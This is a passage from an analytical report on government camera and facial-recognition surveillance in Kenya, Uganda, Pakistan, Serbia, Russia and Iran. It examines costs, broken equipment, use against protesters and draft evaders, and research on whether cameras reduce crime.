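Kenya was one of the first African buyers. Huawei and Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, built a police network in Nairobi that was running by the time Pope Francis visited in November 2015. Huawei says the network includes at least 1,800 cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and a national command centre. The centre was meant to support 195 police stations and more than 9,000 officers. The IDS study puts Kenya's total spending at $219 million, which may include later projects.

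Huawei also says that crime in the region fell by 46%, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. The claim, as reported, doesn't define the region, the period or the crimes it covers. Like the much smaller fall the Metropolitan Police claimed for Croydon, it also lacks a comparison with similar places, so it is very weak evidence that the cameras worked.

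Some accounts of Kenya's failures concern a project other than Nairobi's police cameras. Feldstein writes that a Kenyan smart city had "barely gotten off the ground in thirteen years". This seems to be Konza, a new technology city that the government has been trying to build outside Nairobi. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili 2022) discusses both Konza's troubles and the police cameras. Konza's delays show that Kenya has struggled to build a new city, but not whether the cameras in Nairobi work.

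The cameras had been in place for almost a decade when large anti-government protests broke out in 2024, and people protested again in 2025. The police may have used footage to find participants afterwards, but the network did not deter people from protesting.

### Uganda: 5,709 cameras and who repairs them

President Yoweri Museveni promoted Uganda's camera project in 2017 as a way for security forces to see crimes as they happened and respond at once. Installation began in 2018, with Huawei as the supplier. By 2019 the government had paid at least $126 million, and that year Parliament approved a $104 million loan from Standard Chartered, a British bank, to expand the network. *Surveillance State*, by the campaign group Unwanted Witness, says Parliament did not know the terms of the contract with Huawei.

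The first phase of Uganda's police CCTV project put 3,233 cameras in and around Kampala, and the second put 2,446 in other towns and on highways, according to Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question*. The police give a slightly higher total of 5,709 cameras, at 2,027 sites. The project cost $126 million, or about $22,000 per camera, including the control rooms and cables. Uganda has one police camera for every 8,000 of its roughly 46 million people.

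Estimates of how many work vary a great deal.

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Daily Monitor, a Ugandan newspaper | 1,776 of 5,153 cameras out of order (34%) |
| March 2022 | Police spokesperson | 450 of 5,709 cameras disrupted (8%), network performing at 98% |
| March 2025 | State minister for internal affairs | Average performance of 85% to 95% |
| June 2026 | Unnamed security sources | A "significant number" out of order |
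| October 2026 | Former internal affairs minister | The system works, but some cameras don't |

The two figures from 2022 appear together in Matooke Republic's *Police explain why 450 CCTV cameras are non-functional* (2022). The police account contradicts itself, because if 450 of the network's 5,709 cameras were disrupted, no more than 92% could have been working normally. The newspaper also exaggerated in its headline, calling a third "4 in 10". The police and the newspaper both blamed roadworks that cut the fibre-optic cables. Their figures may differ because the police counted only the cameras they had to move or repair, while the newspaper counted every camera disconnected by a cut cable.

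The later repair bill suggests that the newspaper was closer. In 2023 a parliamentary committee reported that the first two phases had gaps that would cost 187 billion shillings (about $50 million) to fill. If only 450 cameras had needed repair, that would have been over $110,000 each, five times the original price of a camera. Some of the money may have been for new cameras in blind spots, but the committee also described a "massive malfunction of some cameras" and blamed poor specifications in the original purchase. It wanted a special audit before the government spent anything on a third phase.

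Some Ugandan MPs had already called for a halt to the CCTV project that March, when the police asked for an extra 26 billion shillings for maintenance, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Review implementation of Police CCTV Project* (2023). The committee's chair, Rosemary Nyakikongoro, complained that the police couldn't produce pictures of the people who had killed a police officer near a camera.

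An unnamed source gave the Daily Monitor a plausible account of how this happens. Each camera needs electricity and a network link to send its pictures to a server. The designers expected both to fail sometimes, so they specified backup batteries, memory cards in the cameras and cables laid in rings, which let data travel the other way round a break. But the cameras around Kampala had no memory cards, and most of the rings were incomplete. So when the power failed, a camera could keep filming without its pictures being stored anywhere. In one police region, a single technician looked after more than 600 kilometres of cable. Skilled officers avoided the work, partly because the police pay by rank and a graduate constable earns the same as a school leaver.

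In March 2025 Felix Baryamwisaki, the head of police technology in Uganda, told Parliament that camera sites had up to eight hours of backup power and that outages in cities lasted four hours at most, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Police to roll out phase III of national CCTV system* (2025). Aggrey Wunyi, the police undersecretary, said that the third phase of the CCTV system would need another $62 million.

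Fourteen months later, Museveni sent both men and the ministry's top civil servant on forced leave over alleged corruption in camera maintenance. Sanyu FM's *Museveni Orders Probe In CCTV Payment Scandal* describes the president's letter. After sanctions on Huawei in 2019, the ministry gave the maintenance work to a Ugandan company, Dealan Associates, and at one point had no budget to pay it. The finance ministry eventually found 31.4 billion shillings, but officials allegedly held up the payment while a middleman demanded kickbacks. The investigation has not yet established whether that is true, but the contractor was owed money and the cameras were deteriorating.

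In June, sources told Nile Post that Museveni had ordered another investigation after asking why criminals were still escaping despite all the spending (*Where Is Police?*, 2026). They also said nearly 80,000 of the country's new digital number plates were untraceable. Those plates come from a separate contract with a Russian company. In October, a former transport minister told MPs he didn't know whether the plate system was connected to the police cameras.

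The Chinese town of Liaobu also had constant faults and fell behind on its payments, but its contractors kept most of the cameras working. Uganda has almost three times as many cameras, spread across the whole country, with fewer technicians and a less reliable power supply. The police technology department's proposed running budget for 2026/27, which covers far more than cameras, is 22.4 billion shillings. That is less than the police requested in 2023 for camera maintenance alone.

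### Arrests after the November 2020 protests

On 18 November 2020, two months before a general election, Ugandan police arrested Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer and opposition candidate known as Bobi Wine, at a campaign stop. Protests broke out, and security forces killed 54 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda’s Lethal Clampdown* (2021).

Ingrid Turinawe, a leader of what was then the largest opposition party, had warned a year before the protests that the cameras were "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us". After the protests, the police confirmed that cameras had helped them trace some of the more than 836 people they had arrested, according to *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a Quartz Africa article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Uganda had gone from installing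 its first cameras to using them to arrest protesters in about two years.

The article's title claims more than the police confirmed. They said they had used the cameras, but they didn't confirm that software had recognised anyone's face or say how many of the 836 the cameras had helped to find. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020), published during the protests, describes undercover surveillance, officers scrutinising videos and arrested protesters identifying their accomplices, none of which requires facial recognition.

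At the time, the network had 83 monitoring centres with 522 operators. Even with all 5,709 cameras running, that would be about 11 cameras per operator, or between 30 and 45 per operator on shift. Urumqi had over 160 cameras per employee before accounting for shifts. So Uganda had plenty of operators, but it still couldn't stop the protests, and its security forces fired on the crowds.

The best-known criminal case is a success for the cameras. In June 2021 gunmen on motorcycles fired 56 bullets at the car of General Katumba Wamala, then the transport minister, wounding him and killing his daughter. The gunmen had hidden their number plates, so police couldn't look up the owners. In October 2026 Katumba told MPs that police footage had helped identify the men now on trial (Kimathi 2026, *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*). Like the case of the niqab-wearing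 murderer in Abu Dhabi, this one shows that investigators can use footage to identify suspects when the victim is important enough.

### Uganda's crime figures

A minister told Parliament in March 2025 that Uganda's police had used camera footage to investigate 6,688 cases since 2018. The police recorded about 1.5 million crimes from 2018 to 2024, so footage played a part in fewer than one in 200. The share must be higher in central Kampala, because many of those crimes happened in villages with no cameras.

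Police dogs seem to be more productive. Uganda Police Force's *Ministerial Policy Statement FY 2026/27* credits them with helping to arrest 8,460 suspects over a period of at most a year, 2,968 of whom went to court. Arrests and investigated cases are different measures, and both figures come from the police's assessment of their own work, but the dog unit's proposed running budget is only 7.7 billion shillings.

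Reported crime has gone down and up since the first cameras arrived.

| Year | Crimes reported to police | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 238,746 | |
| 2019 | 215,224 | −9.9% |
| 2020 | 195,931 | −9.0% |
| 2021 | 196,081 | +0.1% |
| 2022 | 231,653 | +18.1% |
| 2023 | 228,074 | −1.5% |
| 2024 | 218,715 | −4.1% |
| 2025 | 196,405 | −10.2% |

Crime fell in 2019, according to The Independent's *10 criminal syndicates dismantled in 2019* (2020), as one would hope after cameras were installed. The head of the police gave the cameras some credit for lower crime in 2020 but also mentioned the Covid lockdown, according to Nalwooga. The lockdown looks like the better explanation, because crime rose back to within 3% of its 2018 level in 2022, when life was returning to normal and the camera network was larger than ever. JLOS, the Ugandan government's justice programme, attributes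 most of the rise to property crime and assault, which are among the offences that street cameras ought to deter. Thefts, robberies and break-ins were all more common in 2023 than in 2019, according to Afrobarometer's *Ugandans applaud government efforts on crime but worry about safety*.

Crime then fell again, most steeply in 2025. The Ministry of Finance's *Annual Crime Report 2024* (2025) credits the first part of that fall to a new policy of stationing 18 officers in each sub-county, a small rural or urban district. The ministry's *Annual Crime Report 2025* (2026) lists cameras among other causes. But only a few months later, sources were describing broken cameras and growing blind spots, so the cameras are unlikely to have suddenly become much more effective.

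National totals are a crude test because most of Uganda has no cameras, so the totals could hide a large effect in Kampala. Crime per person also fell by more than the table suggests, because the population grew. Still, the totals show no drop close to the 46% that Huawei claims for Kenya.

One reason is probably that police monitor the cameras poorly and respond slowly. Daily Monitor's *Rise in crime worries Ugandans* reported in 2024 that control room officers sometimes missed crimes on their screens, and that when they did notice, the response team often arrived after the suspects had fled. The Auditor General's 2025 report found the force short of more than 23,000 officers, according to Sanyu FM's *Auditor General Raises Concern Over Police Manpower Deficit*. When no officer is free to go to the scene, camera footage can only help detectives investigate afterwards.

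Uganda's system can also draw on few other sources of data. In 2020 the authorities planned to link it to the tax and immigration agencies. In 2025 the minister said that it was not connected to private cameras, because Uganda had no law governing them, and that police relied on owners to volunteer footage. Dubai, by contrast, had ordered owners to connect their cameras.

### Huawei technicians and opposition phones

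The most serious allegation about Huawei in Africa, reported by the Wall Street Journal in August 2019, is that the company's technicians helped Ugandan intelligence officers get into Bobi Wine's encrypted messages. Police then swarmed a concert that was to have featured surprise opposition speakers, and arrested Wine and dozens of supporters, according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). The newspaper also alleged that Huawei employees had helped Zambia's government spy on its opponents, according to WardheerNews's version of the same Reuters story. Huawei denied the allegations.

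If the report is right, the help was very valuable, because the officers learned about a secret plan in time to stop it. They got no such warning from the cameras in November 2020. But the officers were intercepting the messages of one man they already knew about. Doing the same to everyone who might join a protest would be a far bigger job, and even a city full of face recognition cameras would not have shown them who was going to speak at the concert.

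Governments have also bought surveillance technology from Western companies. Before Uganda's 2016 election, Museveni's government bought it from Gamma Group, a British-based company, and reportedly used it to spy on his opponents. Pakistan bought an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Critics who focus on Chinese cameras can easily miss these systems, which are cheaper, harder to see and probably more dangerous to an opposition leader.

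### Lahore

Lahore, the capital of Pakistan's Punjab province, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016 as part of a safe city project. That is more than Uganda has nationwide. Feldstein lists Lahore among the places where the technology has yet to meet expectations, because total crime in Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next several years.

This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. Punjab had about 110 million people at the time, and only about a tenth of them lived in Lahore. If the city also had a tenth of the province's crime, the cameras could have cut crime there by 30% and the provincial total would have fallen by only 3%, which an ordinary rise elsewhere would have hidden. The provincial figures do rule out that a safe city project in the capital made the province as a whole noticeably safer.

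Officials in some countries may not care much whether surveillance cameras reduce crime. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese surveillance technology as largely "security theater", meant to intimidate.

### Belgrade: cameras without a clear right to use them

Serbia's difficulty was legal. Its government contracted with Huawei for a camera network that officials said would cover "every significant street and passageway" of Belgrade, the capital. The cameras went up, but campaigners argued that Serbian law gave the police no right to use face recognition with them. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, put stickers on the camera poles reading "under surveillance", with a code linking to its website.

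The campaign had some success. The interior ministry proposed police laws that would have authorised the technology, but withdrew them in 2021 and again in 2022 after public opposition. This left Serbia's police without clear authority to use the main selling point of a system the country had already bought and installed.

Feldstein classes Serbia among the "swing states", which combine democratic and autocratic features. Their governments have reasons to buy surveillance systems, but campaigners still have some room to object. In Uganda, MPs have mostly complained that the cameras don't work, whereas the objection in Belgrade was to what would happen if they did. That objection is harder to settle by paying for repairs, but it is effective only if the government obeys the law. The cameras are still in place, and a future parliament could authorise face recognition much faster than a city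 could install a new network.

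## Russia and Iran: finding protesters, draft evaders and unveiled women

By 2021 Moscow's police were using face recognition to stop people on their way to protests, despite legal doubts like those in Belgrade. In April 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women without headscarves and send them warnings by text message. Although both governments punish opponents harshly, many women in Tehran now go out in crop tops with their hair uncovered, and the police mostly leave them alone.

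### Moscow's cameras and Sfera

Moscow had live facial recognition on more than 3,000 cameras by September 2017, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia*, and the metro got it in the spring of 2018. That was within about two years of the software becoming good enough for government use. In 2022 Biometric Update's *Russia uses its facial recognition system to show reporters who's the boss* cited a reported total of 180,000 cameras collecting faces in the city. Reaching that total would have meant connecting about 100 cameras a day for nearly five years. The larger figure probably includes every camera whose recordings the police can search, not only those with live recognition.

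The metro's own system, Sfera ("sphere"), dates from about 2020 and uses technology from VisionLabs, a company founded in Russia. Metro entrances, like airport boarding gates, are easy places to recognise faces.

The International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists* reports that in 2022 police stopped a journalist named Ivanov as soon as he entered the Moscow metro. They questioned him on the way to a nearby police station and held him for several hours. He had no criminal record or unpaid fines and had not joined any recent protest. The officers knew only that the facial recognition system Sfera had flagged him.

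His news outlet, SOTA, worked out that Sfera's picture of him came from SOTA's Telegram channel. SOTA had posted it after police in St Petersburg detained and released him and a colleague, who were covering an anti-war demonstration. Somebody had evidently added the picture to a watchlist, and officers in another city acted on the alert without knowing the reason for it. The software had matched his face correctly, so more accurate software would not have prevented this.

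### Stops before and after protests

One of the first known stops before a protest dates from January 2021, when supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny were rallying against his imprisonment. Reuters' *Face control* (2021) describes how police in the metro stopped Georgy Malets, a photo blogger, on his way to a rally and told him that a "Face-ID" camera system had identified him.

After a Navalny rally on 21 April, police used the cameras to identify people who had been there. Face recognition can't show what someone was doing at a rally, and Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021) reports that police detained at least three journalists who had only reported on it, along with activists who had attended.

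Most of the defendants in Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* had joined the 2021 demonstrations. Police usually relied on footage from the city's IT department, and some case files describe comparing it with passport photographs. Judges ended some cases or sent them back to the police, often citing procedural errors or a lack of evidence. But about 90% of the 153 appeals against guilty verdicts failed.

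After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, police used face recognition to make at least 141 preventive detentions in a year, according to OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group. More than half of these known detentions took place on two holidays when the authorities expected protests. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows 37 on 9 May, when Russia celebrates victory in the Second World War, and 43 on 12 June, its national day.

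*Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, a Reuters report, draws on interviews with 29 people whom police had stopped in Moscow metro stations. All but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them. This account comes from the police, as it did with the Chinese protesters of 2022, but the evidence is better in Moscow because several court files mention a face recognition algorithm and SOTA found the photograph. It would also be hard for officers to pick 43 particular people out of the holiday crowds from memory.

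### Draft evaders

In September 2022 Vladimir Putin ordered a mobilisation meant to call up 300,000 men. Within about a month, Moscow police had detained at least seven men whom the cameras had flagged as draft dodgers, according to press and Telegram reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022). Officers took them to a police station and then to a military office.

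Seven is a minimum, but it is tiny compared with the number of men the army wanted. The cameras may have had more effect by persuading others to avoid the metro, though nobody has measured that. The speed of the change is more impressive, because police who have a working network in a city can use it against a new group of people within weeks just by adding photographs to the watchlist.

### *Glukhin v. Russia*

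In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of another protester. A Russian court convicted him of failing to give notice of a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object". Police had used face recognition in the investigation.

In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a protester's rights to private life and freedom of expression. The court's summary, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023), calls the use of his personal data "particularly intrusive", since his demonstration had endangered nobody. The court saw no "pressing social need" for it and warned that using facial recognition to arrest peaceful protesters could deter others. It also called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, above all for live facial recognition.

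The Russian government had much less reason to comply than South Wales Police had after *Bridges*, because Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

By then the system was also spreading beyond Moscow. In 2022 the International Press Institute reported that the authorities were tracking critical journalists in other major cities too. OVD-Info later reported that the government planned to add face recognition to border cameras, and that Kyrgyzstan had joined the Russian system by spring 2023. Many Russians had fled to Kyrgyzstan to avoid the draft. If the link works as described, they can no longer escape the watchlist by moving there.

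### How Iran's authorities find unveiled women

The best evidence on Iran comes from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up after the 2022 protests. Iran has never let the mission into the country, but the mission's investigators obtained the police's reporting app, Nazer. An Associated Press article on their March 2025 findings, carried by AccessWDUN (2025), and an Iran International account describe several surveillance methods, few of which depend on face recognition.

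| Method | What it identifies | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | The woman herself | Checking students at the entrance to Tehran's Amirkabir University |
| Road cameras | A vehicle, through its number plate | Probably searching major roads for uncovered women |
| Nazer reports | A vehicle, with the time and place | Alerting police to women in cars, taxis, buses and ambulances |
| Text messages | The vehicle's registered owner | Warning that police could impound the vehicle |
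| Drones | Uncovered women, but not their names | Watching public places in Tehran and southern Iran from April 2024 |

Nazer depends on informants. Police officers and members of the public vetted by the authorities enter a number plate, the app flags the vehicle to the police, and the owner gets a warning. In September 2024 the police extended the app from private cars to taxis, public transport and ambulances, according to Al-Monitor (2025). A taxi driver who might lose the car because a passenger's hair is uncovered has a strong reason to tell her to cover it, so drivers do some of the enforcing.

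The mission's published findings clearly describe face recognition only at university gates. Recognition is easy there because a university has a photograph of every student, and they all have to come in through a few entrances. Iran has imported cameras, including from the Chinese manufacturer Tiandy, but reading a number plate is a much older and simpler task than recognising a face in a moving car.

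Shaheen Sardar Ali, a member of the mission, called the surveillance "very far-reaching and highly intrusive" in UN Geneva's *HRC Press Conference* (2025). That description is fair for any woman whose family car the police have seized, but the surveillance didn't make most women comply.

### Why defiance became common

The protests of 2022 began after Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old whom the morality police had detained over her headscarf, died in custody. Security forces killed more than 500 people while suppressing the protests. Many women then stopped wearing the headscarf altogether, and kept going out without it as the authorities added cameras, drones and reporting by app. Their number was still growing in May 2025, according to DW's *Why Iran 'cannot turn back time' on public hijab rule* (2025). Ali Motahari, a conservative politician, told journalists that month that the state's policy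 was "not to follow strict rules".

Iran's parliament approved a tougher hijab law in 2024 that would have brought in escalating penalties and more surveillance, but the Supreme National Security Council halted it, according to CNN's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026).

Even the text messages stopped after the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, and DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) reported in December that they had not resumed. This is the clearest sign that the authorities lacked the will to enforce the rule, not just the staff, because automatic messages take almost no effort to send. Wartime disruption could explain a gap of a few weeks, but hardly one of six months.

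Iranian officials have been fairly open about why they hesitate to enforce the headscarf rules. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the father-in-law of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei, said in September 2026 that officials could not act on headscarves "as we ought to because of wartime conditions", referring to the conflict with the United States and Israel that began that February. Abdol Hossein Khosrowpanah, who heads a state body overseeing universities, complained that whenever hardliners raise the subject, "they say there's a war, let's not make trouble". Both remarks appear in AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian objects for a different reason, arguing that force can't make people believe in the headscarf.

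The Iranian government is still willing to use violence against protesters. Protests over the economy began in December 2025 and soon spread to every province. The government put the death toll at 3,117. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites a human rights organisation's estimate of more than 7,000 deaths and over 50,000 arrests by mid-February. Having just used that much violence to stay in power, Iran's leaders had good reason not to provoke another wave of protests over clothing.

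Going unveiled also becomes safer as more women do it. Niyusha, a 57-year-old jewellery shop worker, told AFP that she decides whether to cover her hair by looking at the women around her (*Iranian women defy restrictions to embrace clothing freedom*, 2026). In central Tehran she saw others without headscarves and left hers off. She puts it on where people expect it, because the police might still stop her "over something trivial".

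### Enforcement in 2026

The headscarf is still compulsory in Iran, but enforcement varies widely by place. RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* found in mid-2026 that patrols had largely vanished from the big cities. In Mashhad, officers at the Imam Reza shrine still told women to cover their hair, but a resident said nobody cared in cafés or on public transport. At one government finance office, an employee asked a woman to wear a headscarf only until she was past the entrance.

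The morality police patrols most likely come and go in short campaigns that miss many neighbourhoods, which would explain why reports about them seem to contradict each other. In October 2025 the UN human rights office cited reports that the patrols had returned (OHCHR, 2025), but in December DW reported that they had disappeared. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* cites a BBC Persian report that they were back in August 2026, and also describes a new "moral security" court in the capital.

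The authorities now put much of their effort into punishing businesses, performers and alleged organisers:

- On 19 July they closed at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran.
- In June a court sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight of her colleagues to 74 lashes each over a concert in which she appeared with her hair uncovered.
- In November they arrested several people for encouraging women to defy the rule on a popular street in Tehran, after closing businesses there, according to Iran International's *Iran arrests several in hijab crackdown on popular Tehran street* (2026).

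Finding these people takes no advanced technology. A café has an address, and Ahmadi had streamed her concert on YouTube.

Vehicle checks continue in at least one province. In August, the prosecutor in South Khorasan, in eastern Iran, reported that the authorities had impounded 28 motorcycles and flagged 70 cars, which are small numbers for a whole province. *South Khorasan Prosecutor Reports Sealing Businesses Over Mandatory Hijab* (2026) relays the prosecutor's own figures, though its publisher, the NCRI Women Committee, belongs to an exiled opposition group.

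### Identifying people and punishing them

A simple formula helps explain why cameras seem to have been worth more to Moscow's police than to Tehran's. Suppose N people break a rule on a given day. The authorities can identify a share I of them, and are able and willing to punish K people. Then, if they don't single anyone out:

Each offender's chance of punishment = the smaller of I and K / N

Better cameras raise I, which helps only while I is the smaller of the two.

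In Tehran, K / N is almost certainly smaller. After the winter protests, the authorities arrested roughly 1,000 people a day across the country. If 500,000 women went out unveiled in the capital each day and the authorities arrested them at that pace, each woman's daily risk of arrest would be 0.2%, whether cameras could identify 10% of them or 90%. Keeping up that pace for a year would reach many of the women, but it would require 365,000 arrests.

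Automatic fines could raise K enormously because they need hardly any officers. The law that the government halted in 2024 would have been a step toward such fines. But half a million women with fines they consider unjust, and families who have to help pay them, are also a political problem that the software does not solve.

In Moscow the police were looking for far fewer people. Suppose 200 known activists might go to a protest, and the police have enough officers to stop 50 of them. If the cameras find only 20, better recognition would let the police stop 30 more. The police can also choose whom to put on the watchlist, so they may need to stop only the people who would have brought others along. Anyone who hears about the stops may hesitate to take the metro to the next rally.

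OVD-Info knew of 595 uses of face recognition against dissenters in total, fewer than the 962 arrests that London's police made with live face recognition in a single year. Its count can include only cases that come to light, and it excludes ordinary crime. Still, a few hundred stops could plausibly have discouraged many more people from protesting.

That effect is hard to separate from everything else that made protest in Russia dangerous. Police detained thousands of people at anti-war demonstrations in 2022 by ordinary means, and critics of the war risked years in prison. The stops didn't frighten everyone at first. Supporters of Navalny rallied again in April 2021, three months after police stopped Malets in the metro.

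## How long each step took: the cases compared

Most of the police forces covered so far took one to four years to go from buying or first trying face recognition to using it routinely. Hardly anyone has measured what happened to crime or dissent afterwards. A blank cell in the table means there is no good evidence.

| Case | Purchase or first trial | Wide installation | Routine use | Lag from purchase or trial to routine use | First measured effect | Quality of the evidence |
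|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national network | 2018 | about 2020 | 2020–2022 | 2 to 4 years | less unrest, 2014–2020 | Fair: contracts, one town's evaluation, one main study of unrest |
| Xinjiang | 2016 | 2017 | 2017 | about 1 year | | Good on detentions: leaked documents |
| London | 2016 | | 2020 | 4 years | | Good on arrests: detailed police figures |
| Essex | 2023 | | 2024 | about 1 year | no effect on crime found, 2025 | Good on accuracy: two independent tests |
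| Dubai | 2016 | 2018–2020 (planned) | 2018 | about 2 years | | Weak: police statements |
| Uganda | 2018 | by 2022 | 2020 | about 2 years | | Fair: parliament, press and police |
| Moscow | by 2017 | 2017–2018 | 2021 | at least 3 years | | Fair: court files and interviews |
| Iran | | | by 2024, mainly number plates | | | Fair: UN investigators working from abroad |

The effect column excludes claims made without a comparison, such as the 10.5% fall in crime that the Met reported in Croydon. China's measured effect starts before 2018 because some cities bought the technology early.

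The median lag is about two years. Measured from 2016, when the software became good enough, it is about four years, ranging from one year in Xinjiang to eight in Essex. Essex was slow mainly because it started late. Its police ran a proof of concept in 2023 and began regular deployments in summer 2024, after London and South Wales had been through years of trials and a court case.

These lags are only roughly comparable. Most dates are accurate only to the year, and "routine use" means stopping people in the metro in Moscow but may mean officers looking through ordinary footage in Uganda. The lag from routine use to a measured effect can't be calculated for any of the eight cases, since the one study that followed a force's deployments found no effect.

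### What set the pace

Lack of money rarely delayed a purchase. According to Policing Insight, the British government has pledged £26 million for a national facial recognition system and £11.6 million for live recognition. Uganda paid more than twice that total, $126 million, for its cameras, but later couldn't keep them running. Chinese towns struggled to pay, but the national network's bigger problem was connecting the databases of thousands of separate agencies.

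Dubai's police had a head start because the state already had photographs of nearly all residents and could order landlords to connect their cameras. Moscow's police also had passport photographs to search, so their lag probably had more to do with low demand, since the first large rallies for Navalny's release came in January 2021, after the network was in place.

Political will explains the extreme cases. The process was fast in Xinjiang because Party leaders wanted mass detentions and hired the staff to carry them out. Iran's leaders stopped sending automatic warnings even though they had the means to send them.

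In London the software caused some of the delay. The Met ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019, and Pacific Standard's *What Can We Learn From a Flawed Live Facial Recognition Experiment?* reports that the system was wrong 81% of the time, presumably meaning 81% of its alerts. By 2024–25 fewer than 1% of alerts were wrong. Legal objections have slowed British police less consistently. South Wales Police stopped after losing in court, but the Gazette's *Police success with live facial recognition pilot scheme* recounts that the Met carried on after the equality watchdog called its policy "unlawful". The Met later won in the High Court.

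Rules can also reduce how much police use a system they already have. Detroit's police tightened their policy in August 2024, after settling a lawsuit, and BridgeDetroit reports that searches then dropped considerably.

London and Moscow used similar technology very differently. Both had tried live facial recognition on their streets by 2017, and both police forces were using it operationally by early 2021. But London's police used a few vans to look mainly for people wanted by the courts, while Moscow's used a fixed camera network against people on their way to rallies. The law explains much of the difference, since Russian judges were unlikely to rule against the police.

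### Were autocracies faster?

The lags in the autocracies range from about one year to four, and the two British forces took one and four years, so the lags don't show that autocracies were faster. Wealth doesn't seem to have mattered much to the speed of first use either, because Uganda and Dubai both took about two years.

The cases are too few to separate these influences. The seven known lags come from five countries, and Britain is the only democracy among them. A regression on regime type, wealth and population would have to estimate four numbers, including the intercept, from those five countries, so one more case could reverse the result.

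Democracies outside the table have also moved at very different speeds. São Paulo introduced a live system in 2024 and plans to double its cameras to 100,000 by 2028, according to an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why crime will decline in (most of) Brazil* (2026). That implies about 50,000 cameras after two years, though the city probably connected many existing ones. American police have been slower. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that 54 of 268 sampled cities used face recognition by 2020, and estimates that 32% of American jurisdictions (range 25% to 56%) used it by 2025.

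Autocracy probably has more influence on whom the police look for and how many cameras they connect than on how soon they start. Xinjiang is the only autocratic case that was clearly fast, and few governments would pay for as many police as it had.

### Ordinary cameras and crime

Researchers have studied ordinary security cameras for much longer than face recognition. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 studies that compared places with and without cameras. The figures below come from the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a summary for British police.

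| Setting, crime or method | Studies | Change in crime relative to places without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 76 | −13% |
| Car parks | 8 | −37% |
| Residential areas | 16 | −12% |
| Town and city centres | 33 | not significant |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | −14% |
| Property crime | 22 | −14% |
| Violent crime | 29 | not significant |
| Staff watching live and responding | | −15% |
| Cameras plus several other measures, such as lighting and fencing | | −34% |

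Cameras that nobody watched live had no significant effect. Only 6 of the 50 studies that checked whether crime moved to neighbouring areas found that it did. Cameras may reduce violence less because people who are drunk or angry are unlikely to think about them. Police now use live face recognition mostly in busy town centres, where ordinary cameras have had the least reliable effect.

Experts disagree about how much to trust these results. The College of Policing rates the evidence on crime as very strong, but the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which catalogues such reviews, gives the review by Piza and colleagues its "low" confidence rating. The estimates have also changed as studies accumulated. A 2009 review listed in POP Center's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* found that crime fell by 16% overall and by 51% in car parks. Another review on the list, by Alexandrie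 in 2017, included only seven randomised or natural experiments. It found that crime fell by 24% to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations but did not fall in parking facilities. The evidence that cameras modestly reduce some crime is therefore stronger than the evidence about where they work best.

Newer research suggests that staff matter. *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (Piza 2026) counts 12 evaluations published after 2019. Six found significant reductions, and four of those six combined cameras with something else, such as patrols or better lighting. In Newark, New Jersey, police acted on the spot in 33% of the crimes that camera operators saw in progress and 17% of those that citizens reported by phone. In Chicago, cameras and gunshot sensors alone did not help police solve more shootings. But police were 19% to 24% more likely to solve a non-fatal shooting in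 districts with a centre where staff brought the data together and directed officers.

Number plate readers are the closest comparison to live face recognition, because they also check everyone who passes against a list. Piza finds that patrols carrying them consistently deter no more crime than they would without them. The same could easily be true of a face recognition van surrounded by police officers.

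### Face recognition and crime in American cities

The most favourable evidence that face recognition reduces crime is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), which followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It compared changes in cities that adopted the technology with those in cities that had not, and found that adoption reduced homicide and other serious violence. This is consistent with the weak results for ordinary cameras, because American police mostly use face recognition to identify suspects after a crime, and arresting a violent person can prevent further violence even if the camera deterred nobody.

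Cities that adopted early had larger reductions, and the study's explanation is that the benefit grows with time. That is possible, but the early adopters had the worst software. NIST's tests suggest that before about 2016 it would have performed poorly on most crime scene images. Police departments that bought face recognition early may also have been better funded or quicker to try other new methods, and the study could have attributed the effects of those advantages to the software. The study makes an effect on violence plausible but does not establish one.

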